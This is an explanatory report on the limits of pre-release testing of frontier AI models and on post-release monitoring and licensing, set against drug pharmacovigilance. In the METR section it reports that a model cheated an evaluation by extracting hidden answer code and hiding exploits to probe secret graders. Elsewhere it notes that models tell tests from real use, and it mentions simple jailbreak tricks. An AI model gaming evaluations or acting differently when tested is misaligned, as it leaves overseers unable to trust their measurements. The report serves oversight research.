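# Monitoring AI models after release for dangerous capabilities that testing missed

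## Why AI models are also watched after release

Monitoring after release means gathering evidence about what an AI model can do, and what people do with it, once people outside the company that built it can use it. This report concerns general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and coding assistants, and especially the most capable ones, known as frontier models. Because these models gain their abilities through training on very large amounts of data, rather than having them written in by hand, developers have to test them to find out what they have learned. Before release, developers look for abilities that could do grave harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks.

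Testers never check everything a model can do. A 2023 proposal would therefore continue the search for dangerous capabilities after release. Governments would license frontier models and could change a licence if someone discovered that a model was more dangerous than the tests suggested. Acting quickly would matter, because a capability is hard to take back once many people use it or have copied it.

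### What a capability test can show

A capability test checks whether a model can perform a given dangerous task. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), an industry body's account of how developers run such tests, gives an example from biology. If experts believe that novices can't make a biological weapon because they lack laboratory skills, testers can check whether the model enables novices to carry out laboratory procedures. In a more elaborate version, novices attempt a simulated sequence of steps, some with the model and some without, and the testers compare the groups' success rates.

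If the group with the model does clearly better, that is fairly firm evidence that the model can give dangerous help, because it has just done so. If the group does no better, the result shows only that these testers did not succeed with this setup. The model may be unable to help, but it may also have refused to answer, or the novices may have asked poor questions or had too little time. The Forum advises testers to distinguish refusals from inability.

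A model's test results can depend heavily on the testing setup. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, describe a test of whether models could exploit buffer overflows, a common programming fault in which data spills past the memory set aside for it. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of them. A project called Naptime then gave the same model better scaffolding, the software and procedures that let a model work through a task, and it exploited 71% at the first attempt and 100% when it could try several times. The testers had improved their elicitation, meaning their efforts to draw out a model's best performance. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), the evaluation organisation METR similarly found that on certain tasks, differences in elicitation affected the results much more than differences between versions of a model.

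A test result is therefore a lower bound on a model's capability. The score is what the model achieves under one setup, while its capability is the best it could achieve under any setup. Philosophers make a similar distinction between performance and competence. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) applies it to AI, noting that a model that fails a task may still have the competence to do it. The point is no longer controversial, and *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) calls it a commonplace.

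When a model fails a test for a dangerous capability, people still disagree about how much that proves. Developers rely on such results. In the practice that the Frontier Model Forum describes, a model that cannot remove the novice's bottleneck counts as posing sufficiently low risk, at least for that scenario. Barnett and Thiergart hold that a fail is not, on its own, strong evidence that the capability is absent. They allow one exception. If the testers are better than any attacker at getting dangerous work out of the model, a fail is evidence about misuse, since attackers will presumably fail too. Testers can gain this edge by using versions of the model that have had no safety training, or by training a copy for the dangerous task. A fail therefore seems to become weaker evidence over time. The testers may well be ahead of everyone else on the day of release, but a year later far more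 people will have tried, with newer tools.

### Three kinds of discovery

People who learn something alarming about a released model may have learned one of three quite different things.

After release, users may find a capability that nobody knew of. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), the white paper from which the licensing proposal comes, gives a harmless example. Users noticed that language models solve problems much better when asked to reason step by step. The models already had this ability, but users had to bring it out. A similar trick can presumably improve a model's work on dangerous tasks too.

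In other cases, users may have reached a capability that the developer knew about and had tried to block. Safeguards, such as trained refusals and filters, are meant to stop users from reaching such a capability, and a jailbreak is a way past them to a capability the model already has. Some jailbreaks are very simple. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science with an advisory panel from more than 30 countries and international organisations, mentions that putting a harmful request into the past tense can be enough. Users also succeed by breaking a request into small steps.

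Finally, someone may be doing harm with a capability that was already known. Anderljung and colleagues give the example of copywriting: the same ability can help a company write internal communications or a propagandist write disinformation. Developers could in principle foresee many such uses, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) says that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems.

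A regulator needs to know whether it is dealing with a new capability, a failed safeguard or a harmful use, because each undermines a different part of the decision to allow the release. If the capability is new, the risk assessment was wrong about the model. Testers have to assess it again, and other models of similar strength may have the same capability. If a safeguard has failed, the assessment of the model may still be right, and the regulator has to consider whether the developer can repair the safeguard and whether to restrict access until then. A harmful use may not require a change to the licence. Closing an account or calling the police may be enough, unless such uses are so frequent or so serious that the terms of access were clearly too generous.

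An outside researcher with ordinary access can find a jailbreak, but harmful use is visible mainly to whoever holds the usage records. Often that is a company that has built a product on the model, not the model's developer.

In practice the categories are hard to separate. If a user gets past the safeguards and obtains something that no tester ever obtained, it is unclear at first whether only the safeguard failed or the original assessment did too. To find out, someone has to test the model with its safeguards off, and they usually need the developer's cooperation to do so.

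### Where the proposal comes from

Under licensing, a developer needs the government's permission before releasing a frontier model widely. Lawyers call this approval regulation, and *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) names the American regulators of aircraft, medicines and nuclear power as examples to follow. Under ordinary enforcement, by contrast, an authority punishes a company after it has broken a rule.

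Anderljung and colleagues, a group that included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft as well as academics, gave three reasons why frontier models might need regulation. Dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly and go unnoticed, safeguards on a released model are hard to make reliable, and models spread through publication, theft or imitation. Under their scheme, a developer would get and keep a deployment licence by showing that it met a set of safety standards. They also considered a licence for development, because a model can be stolen before release. They wanted licensing only for the most dangerous activities, and thought it could be excessive for the systems of 2023.

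Several of the proposed standards apply after release. The developer would repeat a light version of the risk assessment regularly, for example every three months, and again before any large update. It would also open channels for reporting incidents and keep the legal and technical ability to withdraw the model at short notice. If tests had found nothing severe but left real uncertainty, the model would go through a period of especially careful monitoring, perhaps twelve months, before anyone called it safe. A conditional licence is a permission that carries duties like these and that the authority can change, suspend or withdraw on new evidence.

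In the United States, a mandatory licence of this kind is still only a proposal. Some officials had compared the government's plans to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines. But President Trump's *Executive Order 14409* (2026) set up a voluntary framework, and one of its clauses ensures that it creates no mandatory licensing (Tech Policy Press, *Trump signs previously shelved AI executive order*). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, December 2026) reports on Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, a Senate bill that would require approval before release.

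The other half of the idea, watching models after release, is much more widely accepted. Bengio and colleagues, who make no policy recommendations, describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that pre-release test results do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in the world. They also report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. In 2023, this was mostly a worry for the future.

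The American standards agency NIST followed in March 2026 with *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), which drew on three workshops and 87 papers. The report defines monitoring as any measurement of a system once it is at least partly in operation, and gives three purposes for it: to check that the system works as expected in real conditions, to track unforeseen outputs, and to notice unexpected consequences when the system enters a new setting. This is broader than what Anderljung and colleagues had in mind. None of the report's six categories of monitoring, which range from steady service to human flourishing, is specifically about newly found dangerous capabilities. These would have to fit somewhere between monitoring of functions and monitoring of security, so the agreement that models need monitoring does not yet extend to monitoring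 them for dangerous capabilities.

### Five steps and four instruments

Put together, the proposal is a loop.

1. Find: somebody notices a capability, a failed safeguard or a harmful use.
2. Report: the news reaches a body that can act on it.
3. Confirm: testers establish whether the finding is real and how much it matters.
4. Decide: the authority keeps the licence as it is, changes it, suspends it or withdraws it.
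5. Enforce: the developer carries out the decision, and access to the dangerous capability actually ends or narrows.

Testers then use what they learn in the next round of tests before release. The feedback lag is the time from a model's release until a discovery about it leads to an effective restriction.

Four instruments support these steps. Staged release gives access to a few vetted users first and widens it as evidence comes in, so some dangerous capabilities can be found while few people could misuse them and the developer can still withdraw access. Usage monitoring checks users' requests and the model's behaviour for signs of danger. Bounties pay outsiders to find dangerous capabilities and report them. A conditional licence covers decision and enforcement, and it can require the developer to carry out the other steps. Drug regulators run a similar system for medicines already on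 the market, and recent proposals such as *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) borrow from it openly.

Testers confirm a suspected danger with the same sort of capability test that missed it the first time, now with a hint about where to look, because none of the four instruments is mainly meant for confirmation. They have to do more than reproduce the behavior. Anderljung and colleagues count a capability as dangerous only if access to the model significantly raises the risk compared with what people could do without it, so testers must also examine the alternatives to the model.

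The processes for reporting a discovery and deciding what to do about it currently look weak. Participants in the NIST workshops did not know where to report a model's behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw, and one found it unclear what the plan was after someone detected an anomaly. A delay at either step holds up the whole response, so a dangerous capability could be discovered and still go unaddressed for months.

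### The only real test, or too late

The central question is whether discovering a dangerous capability after release can change a licensing decision before the capability causes harm or spreads. *Frontier AI Regulation* includes two conflicting intuitions about this.

One reason to watch AI models after release is that no earlier test is large enough. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has said that a company has to "deploy it to a million people" before it learns some of what a model can do. No team of testers can match that number of users, or the variety of their purposes and tools. The case for monitoring is stronger if models behave differently when they recognise a test, because testers then cannot fully imitate real use. Even so, widespread use can leave dangerous capabilities unreported, because most users only want help with everyday tasks such as writing an email, and some of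 the few who look for these capabilities have strong reasons to keep quiet about what they find.

One objection is that finding a dangerous capability after release may be too late, since some harms need only one user. Once a model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its parameters, nobody can recall it, so withdrawing its licence achieves very little. Parameters can also spread after a restricted release. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for access, and within a week users had posted the parameters on several websites, according to Anderljung and colleagues. But if a model is held back, the evidence that would justify restricting it may never arrive. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for proof leaves society exposed.

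Neither intuition holds in general, because the answer depends on how the delay in feedback compares with the speed at which capabilities spread. The examples from 2023 show this roughly. If a model leaked as LLaMA did, tests run every three months could come about twelve weeks too late. Imitation took longer. DeepMind had a language model stronger than OpenAI's GPT-3 about seven months after GPT-3 was announced, and an open copy of DeepMind's protein-structure program AlphaFold 2 took about two years. Those gaps allow time for two to eight rounds of testing. The examples are few and old, and according to their source they are not necessarily typical. They also measure only how fast capabilities spread. There is no comparable record of how soon the first serious harm occurs, and it could come on the day of release.

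## What testing before release leaves unfound

A test that finds nothing dangerous can still miss a good deal, partly because people use a popular model far more often than anyone can test it. This is true even in the simplest case, where the model never changes, its users ask the same sorts of things as its testers, and no run affects any other. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that test sets typically hold hundreds or thousands of queries, while released models answer billions a day.

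### The arithmetic of a clean test

If a model shows a dangerous behaviour with probability p on each run, the chance that the behaviour never appears in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. When testers see no occurrences in n runs, they can find the largest p that would still give this result at least 5% of the time, the conventional cutoff, by solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and since ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p when p is small, p ≈ 3/n. This is the 95% upper bound on the behaviour's rate, and statisticians call the approximation the rule of three.

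If a dangerous behavior never appears in 10,000 test runs, the upper bound on its rate is 3 in 10,000, at the usual 95% confidence level. At a billion uses a day, that bound allows up to 300,000 occurrences a day, though the true number may well be zero. More testing lowers the bound slowly. After a million clean runs it would still be 3,000 occurrences a day, and testers would need three billion clean runs to bring it down to one.

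The rule applies to a behaviour that testers have thought of and can recognise. For behaviours that nobody has thought of, testers can use an estimate that Alan Turing devised in wartime codebreaking and his colleague I. J. Good published in 1953. They count the kinds of behaviour they saw exactly once and divide by the number of trials to estimate the chance that the next trial will show a new kind. If they run a model 1,000 times and sort its behaviour into 40 kinds, 12 of which appeared only once, the Good-Turing estimate is 12/1,000, or 1.2%.

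This works because any one of the 1,000 trials could have come last. That trial would have shown something new only if none of the other 999 showed the same kind, meaning its kind turned up exactly once. This is true of 12 trials, or 1.2%. At a billion uses a day, 1.2% comes to 12 million uses of kinds that aren't on the testers' list.

Most of the new kinds of behaviour would presumably be harmless, since the Good-Turing estimate covers only how often new kinds appear. The estimate also depends on how finely the testers sort behaviours, because finer sorting produces more kinds with a single case. It doesn't quite measure test coverage, the share of a model's possible behaviours that the tests have sampled, because a kind that comes up once in ten billion uses hardly affects the estimate, though it may be the dangerous one.

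### Forecasting rare behaviour from small tests

The rule of three counts each run only as a yes or no, so it ignores that a query that failed to draw out a dangerous answer may have come close. Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, therefore measure each query's elicitation probability, the probability that it produces the behaviour. Many queries that look safe have a small probability above zero. Even a query that the model nearly always refuses will sometimes produce useful instructions if someone sends it often enough.

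Most of the danger comes from the worst queries, and the worst of 100,000 will usually be worse than the worst of 1,000. To forecast how much worse, the method converts each probability p into a score, −log(−log p). Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, gives some reason to expect the highest scores to rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. The method fits a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extends it to larger numbers of queries.

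Some invented numbers illustrate this. Suppose the worst query in 100 succeeds once in a million (10⁶) attempts, and the worst in 1,000 succeeds once in 10,000 (10⁴). The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. On the straight-line assumption, each further tenfold increase in the number of queries shrinks the remaining exponent by a third. The worst query in 10,000 then succeeds about once in 460 attempts, and the worst in 100,000 about once in 60, which is often enough for an attacker to use.

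To check the method, Jones and colleagues had a version of Claude write queries asking for instructions for 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances, 100,000 queries for each. They made forecasts from small samples of the queries and compared them with the results from larger samples. When they used 900 queries to forecast the results for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true worst case. Over all the sample sizes they tried, 72% came that close, but the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about fifty, so a minority of the forecasts must have missed by a very wide margin. The method did better than a simpler one that fits a bell curve to all the scores. It underestimated the danger 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method. They also found that many queries can add up to a high total risk even when no single query works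 often.

Most of these trials used the probability of one specific harmful sentence, because calculating it requires little computation. A smaller trial with Claude 3.5 Haiku used whole answers instead, and 75% of its forecasts were right about when the worst query would succeed in more than half of attempts.

Still, the largest jump Jones and colleagues tested was three orders of magnitude, and going from 1,000 test queries to a billion uses is a jump of six. They expect the line to hold that far because the extension is modest on a logarithmic plot. They may be right, but nobody has checked, and ten points are few to fit a line to. More importantly, their test queries and their "deployment" queries came from the same source. The forecasts make much better use of a small test than the rule of three does, but both depend on the assumption that users resemble testers.

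### When users search on purpose

People seeking a dangerous answer adapt their queries to the model's replies, keeping what nearly worked and varying the rest. In a few hundred attempts, they may reach an answer that random querying would produce once in a billion queries. The attackers in the Jones experiments did not adapt in this way. The rate of dangerous answers per random query is a poor guide to the risk from adaptive attackers, which depends on how much effort their search takes. A random test does not measure that effort, even if it finds no dangerous answers.

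Testers can also search for a behaviour by optimising prompts or by training a copy of the model to show it. Jones and colleagues point out that such a search can turn up behaviours so rare that no user would ever meet them, and can miss real ones if testers look in the wrong place.

The trials aren't independent either. After release, one user who finds a jailbreak can post it, and a very rare behaviour may become common within days. Before release, test runs resemble one another. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, runs each model five times on each of 71 short hacking challenges. If a model failed all 355 runs, the rule of three would put the upper bound on its success rate at about 0.8%. But success depends largely on the challenge, so five attempts at the same one provide little more information than one. With 71 trials, the bound is about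 4%. Even that is too low, because the same institute chose all 71 challenges.

### What people can get out of an unchanged model

All of this arithmetic is also based on the assumption that a model's ability is fixed on the day of the test. In *Position*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, describe three ways ability can grow afterwards while the model itself stays the same. Inference gain comes from letting the model compute for longer on a task. Systems gain comes from adding tools, scaffolding or further training for a narrow use, among other things. Asset gain comes from combining the model with something its developer and testers do not have, such as classified data or special hardware.

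*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) used published results to estimate how much various enhancements improve a model after its original training. It expressed each improvement as a compute-equivalent gain. A gain of 5 means that the enhancement improves performance as much as training the model with five times the computation. Most of the enhancements surveyed had a gain above 5, and some were above 20. Any extra training typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training run. Davidson and colleagues had little confidence in any single figure because they ran no experiments themselves. The implication for regulators was still that a great many people could afford to improve a frontier model, even though only a few companies could afford to train one.

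Inference gain is now the best measured of the three. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, mostly at AISI, gave six models much larger token budgets than published tests usually allow (*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, 2026). Tokens are the word fragments in which a model reads and writes.

| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
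| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many subjects) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The small gains at the bottom of the table have different causes. Testers already give models a generous token budget on the two software tests. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of the same programme of work, reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on them by about 25%. On HealthBench, performance hardly changed at all when the budget grew more than 600-fold. The FrontierMath figure is an average over only 12 problems, and it varied a lot between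 models.

The gains are large in hacking, where they matter most for dangerous capabilities. AISI measures a model's 80% time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. Raising the budget per task from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million increased this horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14 for the best current models. Models solved about 8% of the tasks only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. AISI also runs a simulated network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months* reports a similar result from the firm Lyptus Research, in which GPT-5.3 Codex's time horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 when its budget increased from two million tokens to ten million.

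The 14-hour figure needs some caution because it may be an extrapolation. According to an earlier account by AISI, the longest task in its suite of short cyber tasks takes 12 hours, so if the suite has not changed, the models attempted nothing as long as 14 hours. In the same account, two recent models were already completing the longest tasks nearly every time, so the suite was becoming too easy to measure the limits of what models can do.

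However, *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that a much larger budget brought one model only a negligible improvement on Cybench, another set of hacking tasks. This is probably because extra computation helps only a model that is already fairly good at the task. That would fit McFadyen and colleagues' finding that newer models reached higher scores at large budgets and solved harder tasks. If so, a test with a fixed budget understates each new model's abilities by more than it did the previous model's.

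Repeated attempts also seem to help more when the model can find out that it was wrong. On Humanity's Last Exam, they added 25 points when McFadyen and colleagues told the model whether each answer was correct, and 9 points when they did not. An attacker working on software can get that feedback by running an exploit to see whether it works, while someone trying to make a pathogen needs a laboratory. Tests with small budgets therefore probably miss more capability in hacking than in biology, though neither AISI publication measured help with biological weapons. AISI adds that the price of a token keeps falling, so a criminal group may later be able to afford a budget that only a government could afford when the model was released.

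The Naptime scaffolding, which greatly improved GPT-4 Turbo's performance, is about the clearest measured example of systems gain. Davidson and colleagues describe an older one, Toolformer, a small language model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It beat GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics, though GPT-3 had taken about twenty times as much computation to train. Teaching Toolformer to use the tools took about 0.1% of the computation used in its original training. Goemans and colleagues stress that such methods spread freely once someone has published them, even when the model itself stays on the developer's servers. They mention a Chinese state-sponsored group that built a complex hacking system around Anthropic's Claude Code in the autumn of 2025.

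Asset gain is much harder to measure, since people who hold secret data do not publish what a model does with it. Goemans and colleagues argue that it could be large, citing Davidson and colleagues' 2023 paper for the finding that specialised data can be worth a thousandfold increase in training computation. The summary table in that paper only partly supports this. Further training on carefully cleaned scientific text was worth a factor of more than 67 on mathematics tests. The figure passed 2,000 only when the model also produced many solutions and submitted the most common answer, which is an inference gain. Another entry, above 3,900, concerns training a model to follow instructions. None of this involved a restricted asset. The measured example therefore shows that the right data can help a great deal in a narrow field, but how much a weapons laboratory's files would add is unknown.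 Few actors hold such files, and most of those are governments.

The base model may still limit what a scaffold can achieve. Systems such as Google's Big Sleep, which found a previously unknown software vulnerability, ran on models at or near the frontier, and no scaffold would have got the same result from a weak model. Goemans and colleagues accept much of this, but answer that even if the limit stays where it is, more potential attackers can reach dangerous results as weaker models improve. Their answer seems right. The limit also matters little to a licensing authority, because the authority has to decide about a particular frontier model, and frontier models have the most capability left to elicit.

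### When the measurement itself fails

Sometimes testers cannot get even a usable lower bound. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks at a 50% success rate. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. On others, it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the secret tests used to grade its work.

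The result then depended on how METR scored the runs in which the model cheated. Counting them as failures, which is METR's normal practice, gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, far outside the range in which the tasks give reliable estimates. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400. METR did not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement.

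METR seems to have had no better option than to count a run as a failure when the model cheated, since such a run doesn't show whether the model could have done the work honestly. This is the cautious choice for a lower bound, but several of the long tasks that would have been most informative had no honest runs. Breaking into the marking system is also a skill that a test for hacking ability should detect.

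METR nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not make fully automated AI research possible, and that it fell short of OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement. The conclusion may well be correct, but because the independent measurement had failed, METR based it on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and on an extrapolation of the long-term trend in AI capabilities. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published thirteen days after METR's report, treats the model as High capability in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, but places it below the High threshold for self-improvement.

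### Capabilities that no list contains

A fixed list of tests consists of tasks that somebody thought of and knows how to mark, so it cannot include an attack that nobody has discovered, at least not with an answer key. Two examples from 2026 come from cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data private. One involved a model that had already been released, and the other involved unreleased models.

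When Anthropic launched Claude Mythos Preview in the spring, it showed that the model could find programming errors in cryptographic software. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the model later found flaws in the algorithms themselves. It found a better attack on HAWK, which is a candidate for a new digital signature standard and had survived two years of expert review. The attack reduced the expected work of breaking HAWK's smallest key size from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸. The model also sped up the best attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type, by a factor of 200 to 800. Neither result threatens a system in use, because HAWK is not deployed and the AES attack covers only 7 of the cipher's 10 rounds and is impractical even there.

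For testers, how the AES result came about matters more than the result itself. The first runs ended with the model reporting that there was nothing easy to find in such a thoroughly studied cipher. A test would have recorded a failure at that point. Testers are usually advised to distinguish refusal from inability, but this was neither, because the model had wrongly concluded that the task was hopeless. An Anthropic researcher replied that models tend to give up on this problem and need a lot of prompting. Claude then rewrote its own scaffolding to look for new ideas. After a few more encouraging messages and about three days of work, it had the central idea. The effort took a billion output tokens and cost roughly $100,000. That is at least twenty times the budget AISI allowed for one attempt at its short hacking tasks.

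Checking the answer was also slow. Claude took about a week to develop the attack, and two researchers then spent nearly a month convincing themselves that it was correct. Testers who set open-ended problems before a release would face the same delay, and might have to decide whether to release the model before they knew whether its discovery was real. Anthropic and several universities have since built a public set of cryptographic test problems, so testers can now test for at least this capability.

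The second case is more serious. In a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The flaws lie in the underlying mathematics and have always been there. The companies told the US government and are withholding their methods. They see no immediate threat to the public. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that US agencies had said much the same three days earlier.

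The companies made this discovery before any member of the public had used the models. If anything, it counts in favour of testing before release, because the companies looked for cryptographic ability on purpose and found it while they still controlled access, which gave defenders a head start on attackers. But it supports a particular kind of testing, closer to research than to working through a list, in which someone tries the models on real algorithms without knowing whether there is anything to find. The companies have not disclosed how long the search took or what it cost, so it is impossible to judge whether a less wealthy tester could have done the same. They are also adding safeguards to their commercial models to stop them from helping with new attacks, so they evidently think those models might be able to help too.

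### What would narrow the gap

Outside evaluators could find more dangerous capabilities if developers gave them more access to their models. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of access. With black-box access, evaluators send queries and read the answers. Grey-box access also shows them some of the model's internal workings, such as the probability it assigns to each possible next token. With white-box access, they can examine everything and train the model further.

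Each level of access makes some of the missing measurements possible. Even black-box evaluators can get past refusals if the developer gives them a version without safety training. Jones and colleagues used token probabilities to calculate very small elicitation probabilities with little compute, so grey-box access, which provides token probabilities, would let outsiders make the same kind of forecast. If outsiders could train the model further, they could imitate an attacker who has stolen the parameters, or anyone if the model is open-weight.

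Evaluators would also need more time. Apollo Research and AISI each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, while the longest arrangements that Charnock and colleagues describe give evaluators more than 20 working days. Less than a week would hardly have been enough to find the AES attack, let alone check it. Developers have reasons to limit access. Evaluators could leak trade secrets, someone with token probabilities can work out details of a model's size and design, and supervising visitors takes up staff time. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of these problems with methods from other industries, such as secure interfaces, confidentiality agreements and a dedicated contact person. Access does not guarantee independence, though. METR acknowledges that OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on confidential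 information, and asks readers not to treat its evaluation as formal oversight.

Larger budgets would help more predictably. AISI now tests models at several budgets and is trying to define a minimum informative budget, the point at which more computation no longer lets a model complete harder tasks. If the score is still rising when the budget runs out, testers can at least report that. Because the upper limit of a model's capabilities is becoming too expensive to find, Goemans and colleagues suggest estimating what an actor with given resources could get the model to do in a given time. A regulator can use such an estimate, provided the assumptions about who the actors are prove correct.

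To account for capabilities that testers still miss, Davidson and colleagues proposed a safety buffer, which starts protective measures at a capability level somewhat below the dangerous one. It is hard to decide how far below. In AISI's cyber tests, a larger budget alone multiplied the time horizon by about seven, before anyone had improved the tools. A buffer large enough to cover that increase would restrict many models that never turn out to be dangerous, and developers would surely oppose it.

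Some of the gap would remain under any of these arrangements. Testers cannot try a technique that nobody has invented yet, or add secret data that they do not hold. A limited release supplies more uses than any test, but far fewer than a public release. METR adds that if future models misbehave less in tests, they may only have learned to avoid detection, and an ordinary evaluation before release cannot determine whether this is so without deep access to the developer's internal systems. Past experience is also an unsafe guide to the size of the buffer, because, as Davidson and colleagues noticed, many enhancements start to work only once a model is large enough. A technique that did nothing for the last model may therefore greatly improve the next.

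## How drug regulators find and act on harms after approval

Clinical trials cannot reveal every harm a drug may cause, just as testing can miss an AI model's dangerous capabilities. Drug regulators therefore keep collecting evidence while patients take a drug, and they can restrict or withdraw it later. This work is called pharmacovigilance, the detection, assessment and prevention of harms from medicines already on the market. It developed in the 1960s, after thalidomide, which doctors had prescribed to pregnant women, caused birth defects in thousands of children. Regulators have done this work long enough to leave a record of how often harms found after approval change their decisions, and how long those changes take.

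### Why trials miss harms

New drugs usually go through three phases of trials in people. *Safe before sale* (2023), the Ada Lovelace Institute's study of what AI regulators could learn from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), gives typical sizes of fewer than 100 people in the first phase, up to several hundred in the second and up to 3,000 in the third. But the medical news service MDedge reports that most pivotal trials, the ones on which an approval mainly rests, enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less.

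The rule of three applies to patients as well as test runs. If 3,000 people take a drug in a trial and none has liver failure, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, the chance that the trial includes no cases is 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 74%. At that rate, if five million people take the drug after approval, about 500 will have liver failure. A trial that did include a case would probably have only one, and its doctors could easily attribute it to another illness.

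Trials can miss harms that look like common illnesses, even when those harms are not rare. Suppose a drug raises the yearly rate of heart attacks from 1% to 1.5%. In a one-year trial with 1,500 patients in each group, there would be, on average, 15 heart attacks without the drug and 22 or 23 with it. Chance alone makes the difference between groups vary by about six in either direction, so a difference of seven or eight is weak evidence that the drug is harmful. Yet if five million people took the drug, it would cause 25,000 extra heart attacks a year.

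Trials are also shorter than ordinary treatment, and six months of follow-up cannot reveal a harm that takes two years to develop. Many trials exclude people who take several medicines. *Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2015) mentions two drugs, mibefradil and sorivudine, that left the market because their interactions with other medicines had killed patients.

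### From one doctor's report to a signal

A doctor who suspects that a new drug caused a patient's liver failure can report it to the manufacturer or the regulator. Regulators call this a spontaneous report because it comes from someone who happened to notice a possible harm, not from a study. In the United States, the manufacturer must prepare a formal report once it has an identifiable reporter, an identifiable patient, an adverse reaction and a suspect product, according to *"Artificial Intelligence" for Pharmacovigilance* by Ball and Dal Pan (2022), both of the FDA. The manufacturer must do this even if it doesn't agree that the drug was to blame.

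The company's staff decide whether the reaction is serious and whether the drug's label already lists it. If it is serious and unlisted, the company must report it to the FDA within 15 days. Staff also ask the doctor for missing details, such as the woman's other medicines. The report follows a standard international format, with fixed fields that a computer can sort and a written account that often contains clinical facts missing from the fields. It then goes into the FDA's Adverse Event Reporting System, a database that receives nearly two million reports a year from industry and several hundred thousand from the public.

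Nobody is likely to spot a pattern by reading that many reports in the order they arrive, so regulators screen the database with statistics. They are looking for signals, patterns that suggest a new risk and call for investigation. Evans, Waller and Davis (2001), in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, worked out one of the simplest measures on Britain's database of reports. The proportional reporting ratio, or PRR, is the share of a drug's reports that mention a given reaction, divided by the same share for all other drugs:

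PRR = [a / (a + b)] ÷ [c / (c + d)]

In this formula, a is the number of reports that name both the drug and the reaction, and b is the number of other reports on the drug. Among reports on all other drugs, c is the number that name the reaction and d is the number that do not. Suppose the database holds 1,000 reports on the new drug, 30 of which name liver failure, and 100,000 reports on all other drugs, 500 of which name liver failure. Liver failure then appears in 3% of the new drug's reports and 0.5% of the reports on other drugs, so the PRR is 6.

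A drug-reaction pair usually counts as a signal if it has a PRR of at least 2, at least three cases and a chi-squared value of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the counts differ from what would be expected if the drug and reaction were unrelated, and a value of 4 corresponds roughly to the conventional 5% cutoff. In the example it is about 119. *A Real-World Pharmacovigilance Analysis of the Safety Profiles Associated with Anti-MRSA Agents*, a study of antibiotics in Japan's database, applies the same thresholds and corrects for the large number of drug-reaction pairs it tests. Europe's drug regulator, the EMA, has built the PRR into its database. One study in the EMA catalogue instead required at least three reports and a 95% confidence interval entirely above 1. The interval in the example runs from 4.2 to 8.6.

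A drug with only 100 reports, three of them of liver failure, would also have a PRR of 6. The interval around that PRR would run from about 2 to about 18, but the drug would still pass both rules, so three reports can be enough to start an inquiry.

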